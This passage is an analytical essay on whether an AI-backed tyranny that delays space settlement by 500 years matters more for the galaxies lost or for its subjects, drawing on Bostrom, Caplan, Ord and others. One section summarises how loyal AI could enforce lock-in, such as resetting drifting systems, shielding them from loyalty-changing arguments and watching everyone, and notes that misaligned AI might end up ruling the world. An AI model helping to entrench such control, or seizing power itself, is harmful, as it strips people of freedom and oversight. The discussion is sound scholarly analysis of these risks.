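Bostrom made a similar comparison in 2003, writing that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He gives no calculation, but he says that galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is 10 million. Ord's figures for receding galaxies give about 55 million years for the same reduction, which is compatible with Bostrom's estimate because Bostrom gives only a lower limit. At Bostrom's rate, a 500-year delay is as bad as a chance of at most 1 in 2 million that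 the regime never ends.

### Why past tyrannies ended

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Ćirković (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan says that luck played a large part in keeping the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century to a few decades at most. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and it took a crushing military defeat to remove the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. If Caplan is right, the short lives of these regimes are only weak evidence that a permanent one is very unlikely.

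Misery did not bring these regimes down either. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao starved millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. In Caplan's account, the regimes softened or fell because new leaders were unwilling to keep making the sacrifices that totalitarian rule required. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping opened up China's economy, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms got out of control.

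These leaders had lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it then stops learning from others and may fall so far behind that a foreign power can easily remove it. A world regime would have neither problem, because its officials would have no better society to look at and no rival to keep up with. Caplan adds that stagnation could make such a regime more stable, because avoiding all change is simpler than working out which changes are dangerous.

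Caplan acknowledges that the evidence is thin. The communist governments of the Soviet bloc fell together, so he counts them as roughly one observation. He also doubts that better surveillance would have made these regimes last longer. The Soviet Union kept its people in fear after Stalin by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and the real threat came from secret sceptics inside the party. He worries more about technologies such as brain scans that could find these sceptics, genetic selection that could prevent them from being born, and drugs that would let a dictator live indefinitely.

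Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. The 25% already allows for the possibility that a single world government never becomes totalitarian, so he must think an existing world tyranny would have at least a 25% chance of lasting a thousand years. A thousand years is still far from permanent, and a delay that long would lose only about 2 parts in 10 million of the reachable galaxies.

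### How AI could make a regime last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI could remove or weaken four things that have destabilised governments in the past.

| Cause of instability | How AI could remove it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | A world regime has no foreign rivals | It might meet aliens |
| Ageing and death | Medicine might end ageing, and AI systems can be copied indefinitely | Most dictators lose power for other reasons |
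| New technology and social change | A dominant regime could keep its lead, or stop change altogether | Stagnation could trap it on a dying planet |
| Rebellion | Loyal AI does the work of soldiers and officials and watches everyone else | The AI might not stay loyal, or someone might hack it |

A regime would also have to keep its own goals from changing. It could store them in an AI system, or perhaps in a computer emulation of a human mind, that could judge how the founders' wishes applied to new situations. Digital error correction would keep the stored information intact. The simplest method is to keep many copies of the data and use the majority value, so the chance that random damage changes the result falls exponentially with the number of copies. If the regime kept copies all over the world, only a global disaster or deliberate action could destroy them all.

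Even with perfect storage, an AI system's goals could drift as it learned about the world. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that the regime could regularly reset its working systems to a version it had tested. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original judge, brief each differently, and compare their answers. Systems that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more. If some argument kept changing the systems' loyalties, the regime could train simpler AI to recognise that argument and shield the others from it. It could even stop philosophical research.

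The regime could afford to watch everyone. In 2022, renting eight graphics chips that together had roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more, cost about $10 an hour. Finnveden and his co-authors expect such prices to fall and AI to make the world much richer. Even giving each person a dedicated AI watcher would then take only a small part of the economy.

They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could give up growth and new technology entirely. Leaving aside the risk of meeting aliens, they also think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. These claims are about whether such stability is feasible, not how likely anyone is to bring it about.

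One objection is that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its owners choose, which might well shorten the regime's rule. But *AGI and Lock-in* argues that if this problem goes unsolved, misaligned AI systems will probably end up ruling the world. The tyrant would lose power but his subjects would still not be free, so the unsolved problem is a poor reason to expect people to expand into space later.

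A better objection is that redundancy protects against independent errors, but identical copies share the same flaws. A hacker who found one might disable every soldier, official and watcher in the world at once. Finnveden and his co-authors say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about threats to a regime's military dominance. A regime could run several different designs, though it would then have to keep them all loyal.

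Rulers also might not want permanence. Few people may be willing to bind themselves to goals they could never revise, and as long as the rulers can change their minds, their subjects have some hope. But rulers could lock in their values gradually, securing the regime for a few decades at first and then for a few centuries, as they became surer of those values.

The evidence on succession is mixed. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, because most lose power before they die of old age. This seems to contradict Caplan's view that succession is the main problem, but Sandberg's average covers dictators in general, while Caplan discusses totalitarian rulers, and both Stalin and Mao died in office. Most other ways to lose power depend on armies and officials who can turn against their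 leader.

80,000 Hours roughly estimates that a dictator who attempts permanent rule would have a 5% chance of success if the technology makes it possible. It expects strong resistance, as well as technical problems and social changes that no ruler could foresee. It also estimates a chance below 1% that the technology will be developed and lead to a permanent regime over roughly the next century.

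An earlier version of the article seems to have been more optimistic. David Althaus, who has written about the danger of malevolent rulers, cites it for odds of about 1 in 30,000 that a totalitarian regime will control the world indefinitely. He thinks it much more likely that such a regime will control at least a significant part of humanity's future.

All these numbers are guesses, but the delay would be the larger cost only if they were wrong by a factor of hundreds or more. Odds of 1 in 30,000 are about 370 times the break-even risk, even though they account for the chance that no such regime ever takes power. A 5% risk is 550,000 times the break-even risk.

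A chance of permanence below the break-even of 1 in 11 million would also be hard to justify. Suppose a regime had to overcome six independent obstacles to become permanent, and each had a 90% chance of stopping it. The chance of permanence would still be one in a million, or 11 times the break-even. Real obstacles would not be independent, because a regime with AI good enough to overcome one would probably find the others easier too.

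### If nobody knows how long it will last

Few people would be certain that a regime would end on schedule or that it would last forever. The expected loss therefore depends mostly on the chance that the regime lasts extremely long, as two made-up examples illustrate.

In the first case, the regime has a 10% chance of collapsing each century. It lasts 1,000 years on average, and the expected loss is about 2 parts in 10 million. The chance that it lasts more than 10,000 years is about 1 in 38,000.

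In the second case, the regime could last anywhere from 100 years to 10 billion, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. It is then as likely to last between 100 and 1,000 years as between 1 billion and 10 billion.

| How long the regime lasts | Probability | Contribution to the expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years to 1 million | 50% | 0.001% |
| 1 million to 100 million years | 25% | 0.1% |
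| 100 million to 1 billion years | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| 1 billion to 10 billion years | 12.5% | 5.7% |

The expected loss is about 7% of the reachable galaxies, and nearly all of it comes from the longest cases. Half the time, the regime ends within a million years and the loss is no more than 0.02%. The table probably understates the loss from the longest cases because it counts only galaxies that recede out of reach. The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable to complex life in 1 to 2 billion years, so if a regime kept everyone on Earth for longer than that, everything would be lost.

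Neither example is a forecast, and the second gives an enormous span of time as much weight as a short one. But the constant risk of collapse in the first example isn't realistic either if rulers can keep improving their security. The regime would then become harder to overthrow as it got older, making very long durations more likely than that example allows.

The longer the regime survives, the more likely it also is to be permanent. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the regime is fragile, with the same 10% chance of collapse per century, and a 1% chance that it can never fall. The expected loss from permanence is then 1%, and the delay caused by the fragile kind adds only about a fifty-thousandth of that. If the regime is still in power after 500 years, the chance that it is permanent is 1.7%. After 2,000 years it is about 8%, and after 5,000 years about two in three. People living under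 it would have good reason to lose hope over time, even if the regime itself had not changed.

### A catastrophe at the start, a delay in hindsight

People have to act before they know how long a regime will last. A takeover can therefore be an existential catastrophe judged by its prospects at the time, even if the regime later ends and turns out only to have delayed cosmic expansion.

In the first of two examples, a totalitarian regime with perfect surveillance rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano erupts and the resulting famine kills everyone. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who give the example, argue that most of the damage was done when the regime took power, because people never had a chance to escape.

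In the second case, people have a slight chance of escape. Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe requires a permanent and drastic loss of potential, so it is unclear whether this takeover counts. Saying no would be odd, since we have the same reasons to prevent this takeover as to prevent an existential catastrophe. But saying yes would also be odd if people later escaped and recovered, because the loss would not have been permanent.

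Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, based on expected value, avoids this problem. Greaves describes a similar dictatorship with a "narrow escape hatch", in which people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing it. Suppose the expected value of the future is 100 before the takeover and a permanent dictatorship is worth nothing. The takeover reduces the expected value to about 1, so it is an existential catastrophe. Losing the remaining 1% chance would be a second existential catastrophe, because it would destroy most of the remaining expected value. If people escaped instead, the expected value would return to nearly 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, using Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for the better.

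If the dictatorship fell after 500 years and did no lasting damage, its only harms in hindsight would be the delay and the suffering of its subjects. In *The Precipice*, Ord calls a dystopia that ends and leaves humanity's chances intact "a dark age in our story" (quoted by 80,000 Hours), not a true existential catastrophe. Greaves argues that we can believe both that preventing the takeover was worth almost any sacrifice, given the evidence available at the start, and that its effects turned out to be far milder than people had expected.

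Judging by prospects raises the question of whose evidence counts. In another of Greaves's examples, a dictatorship is permanent but only its inner circle knows, and a resistance movement goes on hoping for centuries. Greaves thinks the catastrophe happened at the takeover, and that people who learned the truth would only be finding out about it. Conversely, a regime could look unshakeable to everyone, including its rulers, but have a hidden flaw that would bring it down within a century.

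These definitions set a high threshold. Greaves suggests that a "large fraction" of expected value might mean 90%, or perhaps 50%. A takeover with a 5% chance of becoming permanent would fall well short of either, so it would not count as an existential catastrophe even at the start. But its expected loss would still be 550,000 times the loss from a 500-year delay.

A regime that was certain to end could also count as an existential catastrophe if it did enough harm while it lasted. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all, and then dies, after which life returns to normal. By expected value alone, this could be as bad as extinction. She considers the example unrealistic, but suggests excluding such cases by requiring that the loss be permanent.

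### Extinction while everyone is on Earth

A temporary regime can also lead to a permanent loss if everyone dies before it ends. The 500-year case assumes this doesn't happen, but in reality, keeping everyone on one planet for five more centuries would leave them all exposed to the same disasters during that time.

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates how high the natural part of this risk could be. If the risk is a constant *μ* per year, the chance of surviving for *t* years is e<sup>−*μt*</sup>. Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. Its chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million with a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. The chance would have been one in ten with a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000. For the whole genus *Homo*, which has lasted about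 2 million years, a yearly risk of 1 in 870,000 gives the same one-in-ten chance.

| Upper limit on yearly natural risk | Upper limit over 500 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 3.5% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.06% |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that humanity's long survival is evidence of low risk, even though nobody would be here to do this calculation if humanity had died out. They test this with models of how long it takes a species to become capable of science. In the simplest model, accounting for this selection effect raises the limits by less than a factor of two, even if science normally takes billions of years to develop. If the risk were high, the few species that got that far would have had to do so quickly, and they would look back on a short history. Long survival would prove little only if science needed a nearly fixed and very long time to develop, which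 the researchers consider implausible.

These are upper limits, and the true risk could be much lower. It would have to be about 6,300 times lower than the strictest limit for the expected loss to be smaller than the loss from the delay. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Ord's estimate that the natural risk of an existential catastrophe is about 1 in 10,000 per century. Over 500 years, the expected loss from that risk is about 5,500 times the loss from the delay. An asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, so the chance of an impact in any 500 years is about 5 in a million. If such an impact killed everyone, the expected loss from asteroids alone would be about 55 times the loss from the delay.

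An advanced regime could probably deflect an asteroid, and could store enough food and energy to survive years of darkness after an eruption. A free world would have such defences too, as well as people living beyond Earth in case the defences failed. A regime that had stopped technological progress too early might have neither the defences nor the people beyond Earth.

The risks that people create are probably larger, and the regime might reduce them. A state that watched every laboratory could stop a terrorist from releasing an engineered virus, and rulers who feared rebellion would want to control such weapons. 80,000 Hours is unsure whether the safety gained from surveillance would be worth the danger to political freedom.

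Caplan finds that totalitarian regimes have a mixed record of handling disasters. People are afraid to report bad news, and millions of lives depend on leaders' whims. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But once such a regime takes a problem seriously, it can put enormous resources into it, as Stalin's did when it built nuclear weapons.

Suppose a free world would face a 1% risk of man-made extinction per century, and the regime cut this to 0.5%. Over 500 years, the chance of extinction would fall from 4.9% to 2.5%. The benefit would be more than 250,000 times as large as the loss from the delay, but a 5% chance that the regime never ends would still outweigh that benefit.

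Even this benefit might be temporary. When the regime fell, people would face the same dangerous technologies, perhaps with less experience of governing them. If the risk then returned to 1% per century and stayed there, the regime would have postponed the danger without reducing it. The five safer centuries would improve humanity's long-term prospects only if people used them to develop defences that still worked after the surveillance ended.

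## Which views of value make a delay of centuries matter more, or not at all?

The calculations so far mostly assume that value is proportional to resources, so that losing 9 parts in 100 million of the galaxies means losing 9 parts in 100 million of the achievable value. That is true under totalism, but many people hold views on which it isn't, and on some of these the 500-year delay does no harm or even does good. Discounting the future at any constant yearly rate, even one part in a million, would also make the lost galaxies worthless, because nobody would have reached them for hundreds of billions of years. Bostrom, however, thinks his 2003 argument is compatible with some discounting.

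### If value has an upper limit

Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion wonderfully happy people live in peace and freedom, with minimal suffering among people or animals. Few of us would trade a guarantee of that society for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. A totalist would have to make that trade if the better future were big enough. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* points out that this utopia is limited to our solar system, so on a view that sets no upper limit on value, even a 0.001% chance of a near-best future across the whole accessible universe would be worth far more.

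Many people find that fanatical. One way to avoid it is to put an upper limit on value:

*V* = *f*(total well-being)

Here *f* always rises with total well-being but levels off below some maximum, so extra happy lives always make the world better, but by less and less.

To apply this to the 500-year case, suppose *f*(*T*) = *T*/(*T* + *K*), where *K* is the well-being of one fully settled galaxy. A civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve half the maximum value, and one that filled 20 billion galaxies would fall short of the maximum by one part in 20 billion. Losing 1,800 of those galaxies would then reduce value by about 5 parts in 10<sup>18</sup>, a proportional loss 20 billion times smaller than on totalism. The choice of curve is arbitrary, but any curve that is nearly flat at that scale gives a similarly tiny loss.

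If the suffering under the regime goes into the same total as everything else, the harm on Earth and the delay both matter less where the value curve is flat. Whichever loss takes more off the total also takes more off the value, and on Bostrom's figures that is still the delay.

The order reverses if good and bad have separate totals, each with its own curve, which Forethought considers the more natural version. The regime's 5 trillion person-years of suffering then fall on the steep early part of the curve for bad things. With the same formula and the same *K*, the loss from that suffering is one part in 100 billion, about two million times the loss from the delay. This result holds only if the rest of the future contains almost no suffering, because otherwise the curve for bad things would be nearly flat as well.

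An upper limit also makes what we ought to do today depend on the well-being of people we can't affect, such as those in ancient societies or alien civilisations. Forethought finds this absurd. And if the universe already contains enormous numbers of aliens, the limit hardly changes anything in practice. Humanity's whole future would then add only a little to the total, and over such a small range value rises almost in a straight line. The delay would again remove about 9 parts in 100 million of everything humanity could add. Avoiding this would require applying the limit only to the difference that humanity makes.

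Suffering causes a worse problem. A paradise with ten times as many people may not be ten times as good, but a hell with ten times as many does seem about ten times as bad. If so, badness has no limit even if goodness does. Forethought estimates that about 10<sup>22</sup> star systems are within reach. If a single system could hold nearly all the good there can be, the worst use of all of them would be more than 10<sup>22</sup> times as bad as the best future is good. Anyone who gave this worst case more than a 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> chance would have to consider humanity's survival bad on balance.

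A 500-year delay would then be a benefit, because it would shrink the possible hell by 9 parts in 100 million while losing almost no good. People usually want a limit on value because it fits common sense, but this conclusion plainly conflicts with common sense.

### Is our universe too small to matter?

Views that set no upper limit on value have the opposite problem. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggests that our universe may hold too little potential for a totalist to care about.

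Suppose people did not yet know whether the universe allowed unlimited computation or only a finite amount. A totalist would gladly promise to give up all influence in a finite universe in return for slightly more influence in an unlimited one, where far more well-being would be possible. A person who cared mostly about their own life would accept the deal. Our universe now looks finite, so perhaps the totalist should act as if they had made the promise and let other people decide what happens here.

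Many of us are unsure which moral view is right and give some weight to several, and we could make the same bargain among our own views. Someone who has in effect traded away the totalist view's influence over our universe should judge a tyranny by their other values, such as concern for its victims, and ignore the wasted galaxies.

But nobody made the deal, and it is unclear why anyone should keep a promise they never gave. Dai acknowledges that a totalist may not accept the argument. The imaginary bargain might also give the totalist more influence here instead of less if the expansion of space slowed as the best fit to the DESI data implies, because light could then eventually reach any galaxy.

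Bostrom's essay *Infinite Ethics* answers a simpler version of the worry, that anything we do is too small a part of the universe to matter. He imagines that a hundred thousand other planets each had a holocaust. Ours would be a tiny fraction of the total suffering, but it would still have destroyed millions of lives. He argues that an act's importance depends on the absolute difference it makes. Totalists can therefore regard our universe as small and still consider 1,800 galaxies a great loss.

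### People who exist now

On a person-affecting view, only the welfare of people who exist now or will exist anyway matters, so the trillions of people who never live because of a delay have no claim on us. This view removes most of the reason to regard the delay as a disaster, but it can also imply that a much shorter delay would be terrible.

Bostrom considered this view in 2003. If nobody alive will survive long enough to use the resources of space, then extinction is bad mainly because it would cut an average of about 40 years from each life. He compares a loss of that size to world poverty, hunger and disease. On the same assumption, a 500-year delay in settling space would not harm existing people, so the regime's only harm would be what it did to people on Earth.

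A delay of centuries matters more to people alive at its start if a free world would have learned to stop ageing in their lifetimes. Bostrom thought technological forecasts were too unreliable to put the chance of this for people then alive below about 1%. Even a 1% chance of perhaps billions of years of excellent life could be worth more than anything else a person might hope for. This depends on extra life and resources staying valuable, and he notes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than people with much less money. But future technology might offer better ways to turn resources into well-being. If a regime blocked anti-ageing technology for 500 years, everyone alive at the start would die before the regime fell and lose the entire benefit, not just one part in 10 million of it.

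Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives a formula that shows how quickly this loss builds up. The paper asks when people should launch a superintelligent AI that might kill everyone but might also cure ageing. It assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a cure would give them the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, or about 1,400 years. Without the risk from AI, the expected number of remaining years is

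(1 − e<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + e<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>/*m*<sub>1</sub>

where *t* is the wait for the cure, *m*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly risk of death before it (1 in 40) and *m*<sub>1</sub> is the risk afterwards (1 in 1,400). The first term counts the years people live while they wait. The second counts the years they can expect after the cure, multiplied by the chance that they survive to receive it.

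On a totalist view, each century of delay loses about the same amount of value. On a person-affecting view, a ten-year delay loses 22% of the possible gain, a century loses 92%, and 500 years lose practically all of it. The four centuries after the first hardly matter on this view because almost everyone with a claim is dead by then.

If the regime begins with ten billion subjects, they lose about 14 trillion years of life in total, 34 times the years they spend under it. But they would have gained those years from medicine, not from space. A regime could cure ageing and still ban starships, in which case about 70% of its first subjects would be alive after 500 years. If the survivors then shared 20 billion galaxies, the loss of 1,800 would hardly affect them.

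The two views also justify very different levels of risk. In Bostrom's simplest model, launching the AI at once raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years. The same calculation would apply to a revolt against a regime that withheld a cure for ageing. A totalist who wanted only to save the galaxies lost in 500 years should accept at most a 1 in 11 million risk of extinction.

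The 97% figure is a serious objection to the view. Bostrom notes that the risk can also be read as the expected share of people who die. By this calculation, then, a plan that was certain to kill 96% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years each would be worth choosing. Allowing for people's caution lowers the threshold for these lifespans only to about 93%, using a curve that Bostrom takes from health economics, on which each extra year is worth a little less than the last.

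It would fall much further if years beyond about seventy added little to a life. Bostrom rejects this idea because it may confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*'s support for faster AI development abhorrent in present circumstances. In a discussion of the paper, Bostrom says he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, and that it may be one part of a more plausible view.

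A long tyranny raises a further problem for person-affecting views, because a regime changes who meets whom and when they have children. Within a few generations, it would rule people who would never have existed in a free world. On the person-affecting view as Bostrom stated it in 2003, effects on which people will exist give us no general moral reasons. Most of the regime's victims would therefore not count on a strict version of the view, and neither would the empty galaxies. A common repair is to hold that creating a miserable life is bad but failing to create a happy one isn't. That also changes the case for settling space, since settlers would create miserable lives as well as happy ones.

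### If settling space does harm

People who care mainly about suffering can accept Bostrom's arithmetic but count the delay as a benefit. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* argues that nearly all the expected value or disvalue of humanity's future lies in scenarios where people settle space, because those contain so many more beings. The dispute is over whether those scenarios would be good or bad overall.

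Tomasik (2015), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, expects settlement to increase total suffering, even if humans stay in control. For example, settlers might spread wild animals to other planets, and most wild animals may have bad lives. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* adds that expansion could multiply suffering by a huge factor if things merely fail to go "right enough".

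Suppose that only one year of life in every million in a settled universe is miserable. Out of Bostrom's 10<sup>34</sup> years of life, that is 10<sup>28</sup> years of misery, and a 500-year delay prevents 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> of them. This is 180 million times the suffering of the regime's subjects, even if all of them are miserable for life. Someone who counted only suffering would have to welcome the tyranny, and would prefer one that never ended. The intuition behind this view is widely shared. Reducing Suffering's *Omelas and Space Colonization* appeals to Ursula K. Le Guin's story of a joyful city that depends on the torment of one child, and argues that almost any realistic future in space would be worse than that city. But most people who would reject the city would also refuse to welcome the tyranny.

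Tomasik doesn't recommend opposing space settlement. Many people care about it, so he would rather make sure it goes well if it happens. His approach seems right for the 500-year case too. If the regime left its successors more tolerant of cruelty, so that the share of miserable lives rose by even one ten-millionth of its former level, the extra suffering in the remaining galaxies would cancel the gain from the delay.

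War is another reason to fear expansion. Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, argued in 2018 that every second of delay is "immensely desirable", almost the exact opposite of Bostrom's complaint about wasted seconds. The philosopher John Danaher sets out the argument in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018). Thomas Hobbes held that people without a common power over them fight for resources, safety and reputation. Torres thinks nobody could establish such a power across space, for three reasons:

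- Settlers on different worlds would evolve into different species with different minds.
- Distance would make shared institutions impossible.
- New weapons might destroy whole civilisations before deterrence could work.

Trade and democracy have helped countries on Earth keep the peace without a world government, but Torres sees no guarantee that distant colonies would trade or be democratic. Torres therefore wants people to choose the option with the least terrible worst case, which means staying on Earth. The political scientist Daniel Deudney reaches a similar conclusion in his 2020 book *Dark Skies*, with more attention to dangers closer to Earth, such as the risk that technology for deflecting asteroids could be used to steer one towards the planet.

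Ćirković replied to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He calculates that tearing apart the Milky Way's stars would take tens of millions of years and at least as much energy as converting 3,000 Suns entirely into energy. He argues that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage over fleets that had crossed interstellar space, and that raiders could more easily take one of the billions of undefended stars. He also expects minds that no longer evolve by natural selection to lose the aggression that came with it.

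His points about energy and distance are persuasive. His point about aggression is weaker because, as he concedes, minds without inherited aggression could still fight over ideals. Danaher adds that isolation might reduce conflict, since people have little reason to care what neighbours 200 light years away are doing. But Torres's argument requires only that a catastrophic war be possible, and neither reply rules that out. Danaher answers that a bare possibility isn't enough, because such reasoning would also forbid many ordinary activities.

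Ćirković objects on political grounds that if diversity leads to war, it will do so on Earth too, where enemies can reach one another far more easily. The argument would then justify repressing diversity everywhere. He finds this repugnant and notes that the worst atrocities in history came from attempts to impose uniformity. An AI-backed tyranny that kept everyone on Earth would be very close to the all-powerful state Hobbes wanted.

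He also warns that if humans stay at home, aliens will take the galaxies and may treat them worse than humans would. This objection is stronger against staying forever than against a 500-year delay, because aliens are very unlikely to arrive in that time. But a short delay also does little to address Torres's concern. Humans will face the same danger of war when they leave unless they have used the time to learn how to keep the peace, and five centuries of censorship would prepare them poorly for that.

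### Quality, variety and contact

*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* notes that on critical-level and variable-value views, the best future might be a small population with very high well-being. The two views treat delay differently. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only to the extent that its well-being exceeds some threshold. That contribution doesn't depend on how many other lives there are, so the delay still loses 9 parts in 100 million. On a variable-value view, extra lives count for less as the population grows, so the loss almost disappears.

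Another way to think about quality, from Forethought, is to treat the value of the future as the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. If there are five factors and each is a random number between 0 and 1, the average outcome has about 3% of the maximum value. If scale were one of the factors, a 500-year delay would lower it from 1 to 0.99999991, which is trivial next to the likely shortfalls in the other factors.

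Distant galaxies could matter even less if variety counts. The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a view of this kind in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), based on joint work with Christian Tarsney. On this view, the value of a world depends on both its total welfare and how widely that welfare is spread across different kinds of lives. Near-duplicates of existing lives add less and less value, as MacAskill explains in a reply to comments. If only total well-being counted, the best future might be one ideal experience copied across the universe, which many people consider a poor use of it.

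If only the variety of lives matters, losing 1,800 of 20 billion galaxies would matter only if they would have contained kinds of lives that nobody lived elsewhere. The remaining galaxies have room for practically any kind of life that people could have created in the lost ones. A regime that permanently destroyed a culture could easily reduce variety more than the delay would, but the 500-year case excludes such lasting effects.

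MacAskill admits that some of the view's implications for very bad worlds are "hard to stomach". If the same rule applies to suffering, the harm done by a regime that made billions of people miserable in the same way would be less than proportional to the number of victims. Bostrom replies to people who value variety that, unless variety is all they care about, part of what they value still grows with the number of lives. Someone who gave totalism a tenth of the weight would still count the delay as a loss of about one part in 100 million.

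Someone might instead hope for one civilisation whose members can talk to each other and share a history. Ćirković notes that signals take minutes or hours to cross the solar system and years or decades to reach nearby stars, which is comparable to the delays within ancient empires. Signals between galaxies take millions of years, and the universe's accelerating expansion eventually cuts off contact altogether.

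Requiring that settlers be able to report home excludes most of the universe. The journey out and the message back have to fit within the 16.5 billion light years that light can ever cover, so settlers more than 8.25 billion light years away could never report home, even if they travelled at almost the speed of light. Seven-eighths of the reachable galaxies lie beyond that distance, including all 1,800 that a 500-year delay puts out of reach. The delay also puts about 230 nearer galaxies out of range of a reply. A civilisation that wanted regular contact would probably stay within the Local Group and would lose no galaxies to the delay.

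Contact with Earth, however, seems more plausible as one good among several, since it would be odd if a happy life were worthless merely because nobody on Earth could hear about it. Distant galaxies would then still have some value.

| View | Cost of the 500-year delay | Compared with the harm to the regime's subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Totalism | 9 parts in 100 million of achievable value | Far larger |
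| Upper limit on humanity's contribution, one total for good and bad | A far smaller share than on totalism | Still larger |
| Upper limit on humanity's contribution, separate totals | A far smaller share than on totalism | Smaller, if the future has almost no other suffering |
| Upper limit on the value of a universe full of aliens, one total for good and bad | About 9 parts in 100 million of what humanity could add | Larger |
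| Dai's imagined bargain | None that should affect our decisions | Smaller |
| Person-affecting, with no cure for ageing in time | None | Smaller |
| Person-affecting, where the regime blocks a cure | Nearly everything its first subjects could have gained, mostly from medicine | Larger for those subjects |
| Suffering-focused | A gain, if settlers would spread suffering | The gain is larger, unless the regime makes its successors crueller |
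| Fear of war in space | A small gain at best, since war remains possible later | Uncertain |
| Critical-level | 9 parts in 100 million of achievable value | Larger |
| Variety | Almost none | Smaller, unless similar suffering also counts for less |
| One civilisation in contact | No galaxies, if it stays in the Local Group | Smaller, unless the civilisation has a fixed end date |
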